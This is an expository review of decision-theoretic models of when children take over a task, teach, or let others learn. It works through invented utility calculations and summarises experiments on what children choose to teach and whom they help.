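# Decision-theoretic models of when children help, teach or let others learn

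## The choice between taking over, teaching and standing back

Decision-theoretic models of helping come from cognitive science, mostly from research on children. They treat help as a choice among several ways to respond to someone who is struggling, each with its own drawbacks and likely results. The modeller works out which response a person who weighed these would choose. Psychologists use such models to explain what children choose to teach each other and when parents step in to finish a task for a child.

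Suppose a six-year-old watches her three-year-old brother fail to open a puzzle box with a toy inside. She knows about a hidden catch on the lid, and he does not. She is the helper, the person who could act, and he is the learner, the person who has the task to do. She can take over by doing all or part of the task for him, such as pressing the catch herself. She can teach him by showing or telling him how the catch works. Or she can stand back and let him try alone, at the risk that he fails.

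Taking over and teaching solve different problems. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* (Bridgers and Gweon, 2018) separates the immediate cause of a person's failure from the ignorance behind it. If the sister opens the box, the boy gets his toy, but he still doesn't understand the catch and will be stuck again tomorrow. Teaching removes the ignorance but usually takes the helper more time and effort. Nobody can teach everything, and Hyowon Gweon, the Stanford psychologist behind much of this work, told Stanford News (2019) that people therefore have to be choosy about what they teach.

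Bridgers and Gweon also point out that wanting to help is not the same as knowing how. The sister has to work out what her brother is trying to do, what is going wrong, and whether she can fix it without giving up too much. If she is unsure about any of this, she may do nothing even though she wants to help. An onlooker could easily mistake this for a decision to stand back and let him try.

### Costs, rewards and utility

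Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, set out the vocabulary in its simplest form. Costs attach to actions and rewards attach to states of the world: prising at a lid takes effort, and having the toy in hand is pleasant. The utility of a plan is what the plan brings a person minus what it takes out of her:

utility = sum of rewards − sum of costs

Suppose the boy values the toy at 10 and the effort of searching for the catch at −4. If he were certain to find the catch, opening the box himself would have a utility of 6. A person who reasons this way picks the plan with the highest utility, and does nothing if every plan has negative utility.

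Usually, though, people don't know the outcome in advance. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the boy has an even chance of finding the catch, trying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, because he makes the effort whether or not he succeeds. Trying is still barely worthwhile, but it would not be if his chance were below two in five.

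Costs and rewards differ from person to person. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues count time, attention and a damaged reputation as costs, along with physical effort, and learning as a reward. They also allow that some actions are rewarding in themselves, though they think people infer this only when they can't explain an action as a costly way to reach a rewarding outcome. For example, a boy may poke at boxes because he enjoys it, and this possibility matters a good deal to the case for standing back.

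A model of helping must specify whose utility the helper counts. A sister who counted only her own would open a box for her brother only if she enjoyed opening it, while one who counted only his would open it however much effort it took. Most people presumably give some weight to both.

### The naive utility calculus

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues were mainly interested in how people understand one another. Their proposal, the naive utility calculus, is that people assume from an early age that others choose goals and actions to get the most reward for the least cost. Observers can use this assumption to predict what someone will do from what she wants and how hard each option is. They can also use it to infer from her actions what she wanted or was able to do. This inference is Bayesian. The observer considers various combinations of costs and rewards, and combines how likely each would have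 made the action with how plausible it seemed beforehand.

Several of their experiments suggest that young children reason like this. In one, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when they were closer. Five-year-olds concluded that the puppet preferred crackers, although it had chosen each food equally often. In another, one puppet liked crackers better than cookies and a second liked both equally. With the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one, both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet could not climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

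Infants show traces of the same reasoning. Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, cite evidence that three-month-olds look longer when an agent takes a roundabout path to its goal, and that ten-month-olds judge how much an agent values a goal by how steep a hill it will climb to reach it. It is less clear whether infants have a general idea of cost. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that infants may start with a narrower notion of efficient movement, and call for experiments that separate path length, time and energy.

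The naive utility calculus is a theory of how people think others act, not of how they actually act. Its proposers make this distinction explicit, noting that the classical utility theory it resembles fails to predict human behaviour in many economic settings. They compare it to intuitive physics, which is wrong in detail but still useful in everyday life.

This matters for models of helping because they use utility in two ways. The helper uses it as a theory about the learner when she estimates what the box would cost him and what the toy is worth to him. The naive utility calculus covers this first use. The modeller also assumes that the helper chooses by maximising some utility, a further claim that needs evidence from what helpers actually do. Both main models of the choice include this assumption. In the learner-utility model, which Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon (2016) introduced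 in *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, a teacher picks what to teach to maximise the learner's expected utility. In the takeover model of Shachnai and colleagues, a parent decides moment by moment whether to let a child continue.

### Helping as a second-order goal

The boy's goal is to get the toy. If his sister is helping, her goal is that he should do better at getting it, so her goal has his inside it. Psychologists call this a second-order goal. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, gave it a formula, which in the terms used here reads:

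U_helper = w × E[U_learner] − C_helper

U_learner is the learner's utility, and E is an expectation, since the helper has to rely on her own beliefs about what he will do and how it will turn out. C_helper is the cost of her own action, and w is how much she cares about his utility relative to her own costs. If w is positive, she helps whenever his expected gain, multiplied by w, exceeds her cost. The same formula describes hindering when w is negative, because she then spends effort to make things worse for him.

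Ullman and colleagues tested whether people recognise help in this way. Twenty adults watched animations in which a small figure and a large one moved about a maze containing a flower and a tree. The large figure could push the small one, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also move a boulder. At four points in each scenario, the viewers judged whether the large figure was heading for the flower, heading for the tree, helping or hindering. The researchers compared these judgements with those of their own model, run backwards to infer goals from movements, and of a rival model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. The cue-based model did slightly better on the flower and tree goals. For helping, the researchers' model correlated with the viewers' judgements at 0.86 and the cue-based model at 0.67. For hindering, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.66. People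 seem to identify help by how it affects the other figure's chances of reaching its goal, rather than by any particular visual cue.

The study is small, and Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, note that viewers chose from a fixed set of options that included "help". The formula also misses some cases that people see as help. In one scenario, the large figure nudged the small one a step nearer to a flower it had almost reached. Viewers judged this to be help, but the model did not classify it that way because the large figure could have saved effort by staying still. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help others pursue goals they think are very unlikely to be achieved, which a helper in their model has hardly any reason to do.

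Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues argue that people who maximise utility may still give something up to help others because the reward can come late or indirectly, as when a relative does better, the favour is returned, or third parties think well of the helper. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory rather hard to disprove, since a theorist can find some such reward behind almost any kindness. The informative tests are those in which the experimenter fixes the costs and rewards beforehand.

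Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues also doubt that infants start with the full concept of helping. An infant might think of helping as enabling, which means turning failure into success. A sister who saves her brother ten minutes on a box he would have opened anyway would then not have helped him. Or the infant might see the interaction as joint action, in which both children want the box open and it makes sense to keep their combined effort low.

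*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a later set of experiments that found no sign of the full concept in 12-month-olds. Infants first saw one agent clear an obstacle so that another could take a shorter path. Afterwards they looked about equally long whether the first agent cleared the path again or moved an obstacle that was in nobody's way. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses account for the data, was 0.11, so the results were about nine times as likely if the infants made no distinction. A separate group did look longer when the second agent took a needless detour, so the animations were not too hard to follow.

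Three-year-olds could say who had helped when the alternative was an agent who hindered, but were just above chance when the alternative was irrelevant. When they were the ones helping, they did not reliably clear the shorter of two blocked paths. Clearing either path left the agent better off, so they may have been content with any improvement. The sister at the puzzle box has to rank her options, which is harder than telling help from no help.

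### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. The box will be available on n occasions, and opening it is worth 10 to the boy each time. The sister counts his utility and her own equally (a weight of 1), so their totals can be summed.

If she takes over, she spends 2 each time, for a total of 8n. If she teaches, she spends 5 once, and he then opens the box himself each time, spending 1, for a total of 9n − 5. If she stands back, he spends 4 on the first occasion and succeeds half the time, for an expected 1. If he finds the catch, each later opening yields 9 because he spends only 1. If he fails, the box stays shut that day and she takes over from then on, so each later opening yields 8. The n − 1 later occasions therefore average 8.5 each, and the expected total is 1 + 8.5(n − 1) = 8.5n − 7.5.

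| Option | Learner | Helper | Both | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 11 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over | 10n | −2n | 8n | 8 | 40 | 88 | 160 |
| Teaching | 9n | −5 | 9n − 5 | 4 | 40 | 94 | 175 |
| Standing back | 9.5n − 8.5 | 1 − n | 8.5n − 7.5 | 1 | 35 | 86 | 162.5 |
| Standing back, if discovery is worth 16 | 9.5n − 0.5 | 1 − n | 8.5n + 0.5 | 9 | 43 | 94 | 170.5 |

If the boy will meet the box only once, the sister should just open it. Teaching him is as good as taking over if he will meet it five times, and better if he will meet it six or more times. With these numbers, standing back is better than taking over if he will meet the box more than 15 times, but it is always worse than teaching.

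That changes if finding the catch himself is worth something to the boy beyond the toy. He might enjoy the search, or learn something from it that helps with other boxes. Since he finds the catch half the time, an extra value of 16 raises the total for standing back by 8, to 8.5n + 0.5. Standing back is then the best option until n = 11, when teaching becomes equally good. But if discovery is worth less than 10, the value of the toy itself, standing back is not the best choice for any n.

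Teaching gives the highest total in the long run here partly because of the assumption that the sister always opens the box herself after one failure. Suppose instead that she lets him try once and teaches him the next time if he fails. With discovery worth 16, the total over n occasions is 9n − 2.5 for n of two or more, which is higher than the total for teaching at once however large n is.

People do not compute such totals exactly, so Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use a noisy choice rule. The probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(U/κ), where U is the plan's utility and κ sets the amount of noise. At six occasions, teaching has a utility of 49 and taking over has a utility of 48. If those were the only two options, a sister with κ = 5 would teach about 55% of the time. At 20 occasions, the difference in utility is 15 and she would teach about 95% of the time.

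The more weight the sister gives her brother's utility, the less reason she has to teach him. This may seem backwards, but teaching moves work from her to him, and a higher weight makes her mind his effort more. If she counts his utility at half of face value, taking over is worth 3n to her and teaching 4.5n − 5, so she teaches if there are at least four occasions, instead of six. If she counts it double, the values are 18n and 18n − 5, so she always opens the box for him. These results assume that she is always around. If she is away on half of the later occasions, the box stays shut on those occasions unless he has learned to open it. With equal weights, taking over is then worth only 4n + 4, and teaching is better if there are at least two occasions.

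## Experiments on what children choose to teach

Most experiments on teaching start after a child has decided to teach. They test what the child teaches, how much of it the child covers, and what the child leaves for the learner to find out.

The learner-utility model covers a simple case in which a teacher knows how two toys work but has time to teach only one, and the learner has to explore the other alone. Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon first tested the model in *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, and published the full study in 2020 as *Young children consider the expected utility of others' learning to decide what to teach*. The study is also a chapter of Bridgers's doctoral thesis, *Social reasoning in action* (2020), which describes the child's task as anticipating which goals other people might like but struggle to achieve.

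### The learner-utility model

The teacher in the model picks whichever toy gives the learner the highest total utility, counting both the toy she teaches and the toy she leaves to him. The simplest formula that does this needs four quantities for each toy. R is what the toy is worth to the learner once he can work it, p is his chance of working it out alone, e is the effort of exploring it, and t is the effort of following a lesson. If lessons always succeed, teaching toy A gives him:

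E[U_learner | teach A] = (R_A − t_A) + (p_B × R_B − e_B)

Swapping the letters gives the total for teaching toy B. Subtracting one total from the other shows that the teacher should pick the toy with the larger value of

G = (1 − p) × R + (e − t)

G is how much better off the learner is being taught a toy than exploring it himself. It is the sum of the reward he would risk missing by exploring and the effort the lesson saves him. G leaves out the teacher's effort, which doesn't matter if both toys take her equally long to teach, but a real teacher might well prefer the quicker lesson.

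Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a light-up toy is worth 10 to the learner and a musical toy is worth 6. Each comes in an easy version, which he works out alone 90% of the time for an effort of 1, and a hard version, which he works out half the time for an effort of 2. Any lesson takes 1 off his total. The teacher can teach him either a hard musical toy or an easy light-up toy, and he explores the other alone. If she teaches the musical toy, he gets 6 − 1 = 5 from the lesson and 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from exploring, for a total of 13. If she teaches the light-up toy, he gets 10 − 1 = 9 from the lesson and 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 from exploring, for a total of 10. She should therefore teach the musical toy, even though it is worth less to him, because he will probably work out the light-up toy without her.

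The table applies the noisy choice rule from the puzzle-box example to this pair and four others, with κ set at 2.

| Pair of toys | Better one to teach | Difference in the learner's utility | Chance that the teacher picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-up and musical, both easy | Light-up | 0.4 | 55% |
| Light-up and musical, both hard | Light-up | 2 | 73% |
| Two light-up toys, one easy and one hard | Hard one | 5 | 92% |
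| Easy light-up and hard musical | Musical | 3 | 82% |
| Hard light-up and easy musical | Light-up | 5.4 | 94% |

How fun a toy is affects the choice only because the learner might miss out on it. When both toys are easy, he will probably get to enjoy the light-up toy anyway, so teaching it is worth hardly more than teaching the musical one. If he were certain to work out both toys, their rewards would not affect the choice, and only the effort would matter.

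The formula also assumes that he explores the toy he is left with. A real child might not try a fiddly toy. If exploring the hard musical toy took an effort of 4, his expected gain would be 0.5 × 6 − 4 = −1, so he would do better not to try. A lesson would then be worth 5 to him, which is the toy's full value of 6 minus 1 for the lesson.

### Light-up and musical toys

To test the model, Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon needed to know beforehand how rewarding and how difficult each toy was. According to Stanford News, they had already established that children generally found an orb that lit up in different colours more interesting than a toy that played music. They varied difficulty by changing the number of buttons and the combination that made the toy work. The toys in each pair differed in how interesting they were, how difficult they were, or both.

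Children aged five to seven each explored two toys alone. The experimenter then said that a friend would need help learning to play with the toys later, and asked which one the child wanted to teach. The children's choices were consistent with the model in all six conditions. Bridgers told Stanford News that children gave priority to both the harder toy and the cooler one.

This rules out explanations based on fun or difficulty alone. A child who thought only about fun would have no preference between two equally enjoyable toys of different difficulty, and a child who thought only about difficulty would have none between two equally hard toys. A rule of thumb that uses both is harder to rule out. For example, a rule that gives each toy one point for being fun and another for being hard would pick the same toy as the model in most pairs. But under the points rule, fun matters equally whether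 the toys are easy or hard, while in the model it matters more when they are hard, as in the first two rows of the table. A convincing test would compare the size of children's preferences in those two cases, as well as the direction.

Two results in the 2020 paper suggest that children considered the learner and did not simply teach what was fresh in their minds, as a girl might if she had just enjoyed the orb and struggled with its buttons. Children went by the learner's utility in some contexts and by their own in others, so they could tell the two apart. They also took account of difficulty that they had not experienced themselves, so they must have worked out how hard the toy would be for someone else. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues attribute this sort of inference to the naive utility calculus.

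A child's own experience can still be a good guide to what to teach. Ronfard, Was and Harris reported in 2016 that children teach methods they could not discover for themselves. A child who has searched for a method and failed has fairly strong evidence that the next child will fail too or, in the model's terms, that p is low.

Contrary to what the model implies, two of the older children in the Stanford study wanted to leave the harder toy for the learner to explore. When asked why, they said they wanted to give him the chance to figure out a challenging problem. Gweon called this an intuition that great teachers have, and said that researchers cannot yet fully explain when people see the effort of learning as a negative and when as a positive.

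Suppose the learner gets a bonus D for working out a toy by himself. A lesson takes away his chance of that bonus, so G falls by p × D. If D is the same for every toy, this is mainly a reason to leave him the easy toy, which he will probably work out. To justify leaving him the hard toy, these two children would have to believe that discovering a hard toy is worth a good deal more than discovering an easy one. For the hard musical toy and the easy light-up toy, with no bonus for discovering the easy one, D would have to be more than 6, which is as much as the musical toy itself is worth to him. Some children, and many teachers, may well believe this, but we can't infer that belief about the value of struggle from how fun and difficult the toys are.

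### How many buttons to press

A teacher who has chosen a subject must decide how much of it to cover. Teaching too little may mislead the learner, and teaching too much wastes both people's time. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz (2014), in *Children consider prior knowledge and the cost of information*, examined this with toys that had a row of 20 identical buttons. Three buttons played tunes and the other 17 did nothing, and the only way to tell them apart was to press them.

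Whether three presses are enough depends on what the learner already believes. Suppose a toy has 20 buttons and only three work, but the learner is 90% sure that they all do, since buttons usually work. He watches a teacher press three buttons and hears three tunes. A teacher who presses only working buttons would give the same demonstration if all 20 worked, so he is still 90% sure that the other 17 do. She needs to press those as well to correct him. If he already knows that only a few buttons on these toys work, three presses are enough.

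The experimenters gave 32 five- and six-year-olds four of these toys to explore, with magnets to mark the buttons that played. For half the children, the experimenter brought out an Elmo puppet after the first toy, so that Elmo watched them explore the other three. The rest met Elmo only after they had explored all four. Every child then had to show Elmo the first toy, which he had never seen. To stop children from explaining it in words, the experimenter said Elmo spoke only "Jabberwocky".

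All but one of the children pressed all three working buttons. Children whose Elmo had seen none of the toys pressed an average of 13.7 of the 17 silent buttons, compared with 7.5 for those whose Elmo had watched. Eleven of the 16 children with an uninformed Elmo pressed all 17, as did five of the 16 with an informed one. The researchers' one-sided test of these counts gave p = 0.038, but a two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the difference in averages (p = 0.02) is the better evidence.

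About a third of the children in each group did not do what the analysis recommends. Five children with an informed Elmo pressed every button, and five with an uninformed Elmo left out some of the silent ones. On average, the children took account of what Elmo knew, but many seem not to have noticed it or not to have cared.

In a larger experiment, Gweon and colleagues asked 108 children aged five to seven to judge other teachers. Two "Toymaker" puppets showed the toys to Bert and Ernie. One pressed only the three working buttons, and the other pressed all 20. The experimenter then pointed to a cabinet full of similar toys and asked each child which Toymaker they would rather learn from. When Bert and Ernie already knew that few buttons worked, 65% of children chose the Toymaker who pressed three, compared with 38% when Bert and Ernie did not know this.

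By this time every child had explored two of the toys and knew that most of the buttons were silent, so three presses would have been enough for the children themselves in either condition. Most still preferred the thorough Toymaker when Bert and Ernie had been ignorant, which suggests that they were judging how well each Toymaker had taught his pupil and not just which demonstration would suit the children themselves.

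The paper also splits the children by age. Among the older half, 70% chose the quicker Toymaker when the pupils were informed and 33% when they were not, a clear difference. Among the younger half the figures were 59% and 44%, and the paper reports p = 0.04, which does not quite fit those percentages. With 27 children in each group, they correspond to 16 children against 12, and a two-sided version of the same test gives about 0.4. The experiment therefore shows much less about the younger children than the researchers claim, although the Elmo experiment, in which the children were under six on average, provides some of the missing evidence.

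Neither experiment shows whether the children were trying to spare the learner, themselves or both. Pressing 17 silent buttons is tedious for the teacher as well as for the learner watching. The learner-utility model includes only the learner's boredom, but a child who stopped after three buttons may have been sparing herself. Gweon and colleagues include the burden on both in one trade-off.

The researchers also had to give children a reason to keep demonstrations short. They note that children might have cared less about a long demonstration if there had not been a cabinet full of toys still to learn, and that adults in one of their earlier studies did not necessarily rate teachers lower for giving more information than required. Speech would also change the trade-off, because a teacher who could press three buttons and say that the rest don't work would tell the learner everything with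 almost no effort and have no reason to leave anything out.

An incomplete lesson can also leave a learner with a false belief that he would not have picked up by exploring. Gweon and colleagues cite a study by Bonawitz and others (2011) in which a teacher showed preschoolers one function of a new toy. The children concluded that it had no others, because they assumed that a teacher who knew of more would have shown them. The 20-button toy can lead to the opposite error, because the buttons all look alike and a learner who hears three of them play will expect the others to play too.

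### Showing the lights or explaining the toy

The sister could open the puzzle box for her brother or show him how the catch works. Gweon, Chu and Schulz (2014), in *To give a fish or to teach how to fish?*, ran an experiment that comes fairly close to this choice. Their toy had a blue block and a yellow block, a black mat and a white mat, and two boxes that could light up, one red and one green. The blue block lit the red box and the yellow block lit the green one, whichever mat the block was placed on.

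A child could reach one mat from her seat. The other was about six feet away on a table, and she had to walk round the table or climb on it to use that mat. She could show someone the coloured lights with the near mat alone, but to show that the mats did not matter, she had to try at least three of the four pairings of block and mat, which meant going to the far one.

After 48 children aged four to six had played with the toy, the experimenter introduced Elmo. She told half of them that Elmo really wanted to see red and green lights, and the other half that he wanted to learn how the toy worked. The demonstrations lasted about equally long in the two groups (46 and 57 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant), but the children did different things with the time:

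| What the children did for Elmo | Elmo wanted to see the lights | Elmo wanted to know how the toy worked |
|---|---|---|
| Placements of a block on a mat | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Placements on the near mat | 3.75 | 6.37 |
| Placements on the far mat | 1.42 | 4.88 |
| Trips between the mats | 1.29 | 3.25 |
| Children who showed that only the blocks matter | 17% | 54% |

The difference on the near mat could easily be due to chance (p = 0.187). The difference was more reliable on the far mat (p = 0.022), which took more effort to use and was needed only for an explanation. Children seem to have made the extra effort when it would teach Elmo something.

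Children may also have given complete explanations by accident. Only four pairings of block and mat exist, so a child who felt she had been set a hard question and did everything she could think of would have covered them all. Gweon and colleagues reply that children could have done plenty of useless things, such as stacking the blocks, and that they gave informative evidence early. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how informative their first four placements were, children explaining the toy averaged 1.58 and those showing the lights averaged 0.67.

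Before Elmo appeared, the experimenter asked the children to predict what different pairings would do. Among those asked to explain the toy, 13 answered everything correctly and 11 did not, and the paper reports that both groups placed the blocks about equally often (11.5 and 11.0 times). Confused children were therefore not inflating the average. But similar counts are also what one would expect if some of the children were only trying everything.

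Even on the favourable reading, nearly half of the children who were supposed to explain the toy did not show Elmo that the mats were irrelevant. *From exploration to instruction* (Gweon and Schulz, 2019) reports that children fit their demonstrations to the observer's competence as well as to what he wants.

The experimenter, though, had decided whether Elmo would be given a result or taught how to get it. The children had to work out what each request called for, which is a skill, but they never had to choose between helping and teaching. Gweon and colleagues suggest that a teacher should be more willing to explain something that will be useful repeatedly, but they leave this to future work.

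### Younger children

A good teacher has to understand that evidence changes what another person believes. *Controlling the message* tested this understanding in 64 preschoolers, who were asked to pick a pair of blocks that would convey a rule to someone else. The rule covered either all the blocks or only the red ones. Half the children were asked to teach the true rule, and the other half to deceive the other person into believing a false one.

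Of the six possible pairs, two conveyed the rule about all the blocks and one conveyed the rule about the red ones, so a child picking at random would have conveyed the intended rule at most a third of the time. Of the 32 children teaching, 20 picked a pair that conveyed the true rule, and of the 32 deceiving, 18 picked a pair that conveyed the false one. Preschoolers can therefore choose evidence for its effect on what someone believes, and do so nearly as well when they mean to mislead. This fits the formula for second-order goals, in which helping and hindering differ only in the sign of one weight.

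Qiu and Moll (2022) review the evidence in *Children's Pedagogical Competence* and conclude that preschoolers have an "astonishing understanding of and capacity for teaching". They also argue that researchers need a definition that separates teaching from weaker kinds of social learning. Such a definition matters most for the youngest children, since a toddler who repeats an action in front of someone may be teaching it or just doing it again.

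Toddlers do not seem to choose what to pass on in the way that older children do. *Two-year-old children preferentially transmit simple actions but not pedagogically demonstrated actions* reports that two-year-olds favoured simple actions and were no more likely to pass on an action when an adult had signalled that it was meant as a lesson. The five- to seven-year-olds in the Stanford study, by contrast, favoured the toy that was harder to learn. A preference for simple actions would make sense if toddlers were choosing what was easiest for them to perform. It is much harder to explain as a judgement about what the other person could not manage alone, although a toddler might also reasonably think that others can learn a simple action from her.

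### Teachers who misjudge what learners know

The calculations above take p and e as given, but a real teacher has to estimate them. If her estimates are wrong, she can reason correctly from there and still teach the wrong thing. For example, if she mistakenly thinks the learner could easily work out the hard musical toy on his own, she would value a lesson on it at 0.6 instead of 4. She would then teach the easy light-up toy, where a lesson is worth 1, and the learner would end up with 10 instead of 13.

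According to *The cultural evolution of teaching*, three-year-olds who have taught another child a game tend to treat their teaching as proof that the child has learned it, and may not check. Four- and five-year-olds look at how the other child plays and can infer what he knows from his mistakes. Five-year-olds, unlike three-year-olds, can also tell deliberate teaching from an ignorant person merely copying a knowledgeable one.

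Adults make a subtler version of the error. Aboody's *NSF GRFP Research Plan Fall 2016* (2016), a proposal for doctoral research, notes that children and adults teach accurately in experiments where they must choose exactly one piece of information to show, but that their choices seem to get worse over longer interactions. Tutors often overestimate how much correct knowledge their pupils have, so they have trouble finding and closing the gaps. Aboody proposed to investigate why people teach well in some situations and not in others, and she and her colleagues later studied teachers who misjudge what learners already think.

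One likely reason for the contrast is that the experiments made it easy for children to tell what the learner knew. In the study with Bert and Ernie, the experimenter said that they had never seen the toys. In the other 20-button experiment, the child had to remember only whether Elmo had been sitting on the table. A tutor has to infer what a pupil believes from his answers, including correct answers he reached by a wrong method.

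A teacher who is unsure how much a pupil knows usually does less harm by saying too much than by saying too little. A child who wrongly assumed that Elmo knew some buttons were silent would press the three that played and stop, and Elmo would conclude that all 20 played. A child who underestimated him would press 17 buttons unnecessarily and waste a minute of his time.

### What the children could not choose

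All these children had been asked to teach, or at least to show something to someone. In the Stanford study, children who left one toy for the learner to explore always taught the other. The choice shows which toy a child thought most needed a lesson, but not when she would decide that the learner needed no lesson at all, or whether she would have offered one if nobody had asked.

None of these experiments let children choose among taking over, teaching and standing back. The lights experiment included something like the first two, but the experimenter assigned them. The toy experiments included something like the last two, but split them between two toys. Inferring how a child would rank all three therefore requires combining studies with different materials, learners and requests, and their results may not be comparable.

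The experiments also left out how often the learner would face the task, which largely decided whether the sister at the puzzle box should teach or just press the catch. The friend in the Stanford study was going to play with the toys later, but children heard nothing about how often. The cabinet of similar toys in the Toymaker experiment did suggest that more lessons would follow, but these were for the child's own learning, and the cabinet was there to make long demonstrations seem tedious. With a small change to the instructions, these experiments could test whether a six-year-old would teach her brother to work a catch he will meet every day but simply open a box he will see once.

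Children also have reasons of their own for acting, which the learner-utility model omits. Asaba and Gweon (2018) reported in *Look, I can do it!* that young children pass up opportunities to teach others in order to demonstrate their own competence. For such a child, opening the box in front of her brother brings a reward that explaining it does not. An experiment that offered all three options would have to control for this, for instance by having some children help where nobody could see who had opened the box.

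## Experiments on whom children help and how

In the teaching experiments, children had a lesson to give to a learner who was not yet struggling. Other experiments have put children in front of someone who is failing at a task and recorded whether they help, whom they help, and how. In terms of the formula for second-order goals, these experiments vary the helper's cost, the learner's gain, or the kind of help that would produce a gain, but rarely more than one at a time.

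### The helper's own cost

Children seem to take effort into account before they are two. Sommerville, Enright and colleagues (2018), in *Infants' prosocial behavior is governed by cost-benefit analyses*, gave 160 infants aged 18 months the chance to help an experimenter by carrying either a heavy or a light block across a room. The infants helped less when they expected the carrying to be hard. Infants are also more likely to drop a heavy block, so some may have been put off by the chance of failing and not by the effort. In the formula, that would lower the expected gain instead of raising the cost, but the infants would behave the same way.

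In the University of Washington's *Even toddlers weigh risks, rewards when making choices* (2018), Sommerville compares infants to adults who would lend a neighbour $5 but not $500, and would lend a close friend $500. In the formula, the size of the loan corresponds to the helper's cost, and the friendship to the weight the helper gives to the other person's utility.

A study of older children found that they were no less likely to help when it meant giving up treats. Nielsen, Gigante and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Direct cost does not impact on young children's spontaneous helping behavior*, showed 45 four-year-olds how to use three tools to push treats out of a box. A second adult then tried to get the treats with her fingers or the wrong tool, and the researchers recorded whether the child helped her within 30 seconds. Some children knew that she would keep the jellybeans if she succeeded,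 but that they would get another turn and the jellybeans if she failed. Others knew that she disliked jellybeans and would give them to the child. A third group heard nothing about who would get them.

Out of three opportunities, children helped 2.67 times on average when helping lost them jellybeans, 2.47 times when it earned them jellybeans, and 2.87 times when they had been told nothing about jellybeans. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Children who helped every time got quicker, taking 4.9 seconds on the first occasion and 2.7 on the third, although those who lost jellybeans by helping had given up more by then.

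This result does not show that four-year-olds ignore cost, because 37 of the 45 children helped every time, which left little room for cost to make a difference. Under the noisy choice rule from the puzzle-box example, if helping is better than not helping by 6 and κ is 1, a child helps 99.8% of the time. A cost of 2 lowers this to 98.2%, too small a difference to detect with 15 children in each group. If helping is better by only 1, the same cost lowers the rate from 73% to 27%.

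What children have to give up may also matter. Nielsen and colleagues expected an effect partly because toddlers in an earlier study were less willing to lend an adult their own blanket than to give her one that was already hers. The four-year-olds gave up only the chance of a treat, which may be easier than giving up something they already have.

### The learner's need

How much a person needs help depends on what would happen without it. Handing a spoon to an adult who is about to reach it herself saves her only a second or two, while an adult who can't reach it would have to go without. Many early experiments did not separate needing help from wanting the object, because the adult who needed help was also the only one who wanted the object.

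In *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, Paulus (2019) separated responding to need from wanting to join in by having two adults want the same thing but differ in how much they needed help. In one of his six tasks, both adults had a xylophone and reached for a drumstick that had fallen off the table, but only one had other drumsticks close by. In another, both were carrying books and wanted to sit on a chair with a cup on it, but only one had a free hand. The adults reached and looked disappointed in the same way, so a child who only wanted to join in had no reason to prefer either.

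The 3.5-year-olds helped the adult in need in 88 trials and the adult who could manage without help in 62, and helped neither in 142. The 1.5-year-olds helped the adult in need in 30 trials and the other adult in 40, and helped neither in 202. The older children's preference for the adult in need is statistically reliable (p = 0.010), but the younger children's apparent preference for the other adult is not (p = 0.148). Only 20 of the younger children helped at all, so the experiment provides little evidence about how toddlers choose.

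Even the older children only weakly preferred to help the adult in need. They split 88 to 62, so under the noisy choice rule, the noise in their choices, κ, was almost three times the extra value they saw in helping that adult. Someone who thought only about need would hardly ever have handed the drumstick to the adult who already had some.

Preschoolers did somewhat better when they could send someone else to help. In *Preschoolers consider expected task difficulty to decide what to do* (Bennett-Pierre, Asaba and Gweon, 2018), children aged three to five saw two puppets, one with a tower of 6 blocks to build and the other with a tower of 15. A third puppet could help only one of them. Of the 90 children who could tell which tower was harder to build, 68% sent the third puppet to help with that one. Another 90 children chose which tower Cookie Monster should build to reach a cookie as fast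 as he could, and 34% chose the harder one. Adults were more consistent, with 85% choosing the harder tower for the helper and 6% choosing it for Cookie Monster. The researchers found no effect of age between three and five.

Bennett-Pierre and colleagues point out that this is a strange choice for someone who wants to keep total effort low. A lesson can save a learner a long search and take the teacher little effort, but help with building only moves work from one person to another. If the third puppet lays half the blocks, she saves her friend 7.5 blocks on the large tower or 3 on the small one, and lays the same number herself. If she gives equal weight to her friend's effort and her own, helping with either tower is no better or worse than not helping. She should help with the large tower if she gives her friend's effort more weight than her own, and with neither if she gives it less.

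Saving time gives her a reason to help with the large tower that doesn't depend on the weight. If everyone lays one block a minute and she helps with the large tower, both friends finish within 7.5 minutes. If she helps with the small tower, one of them is still building after 15. But the children weren't told about any deadline, and Bennett-Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the children may simply have followed a rule of helping whoever has more to do. The children also spent no effort on helping, since the puppet had to lay the blocks.

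In *Competence-based helping*, Sierksma and Shutts (2021) told 128 American children aged four to eight that two levers were each connected to a different room, where another child was doing a puzzle or shooting balls into a hoop. The levers were rather stiff, and each push that produced a beep helped the child in that room a little more. A recording said that one child was good at the task and the other was not. The experimenter then sat behind a curtain for up to seven minutes while the participants pushed either lever as often as they liked.

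Among children aged five and over, 63% pushed more for the less able child. Only 24% of the four-year-olds did so, while 36% pushed more for the more able child and 40% pushed equally for both.

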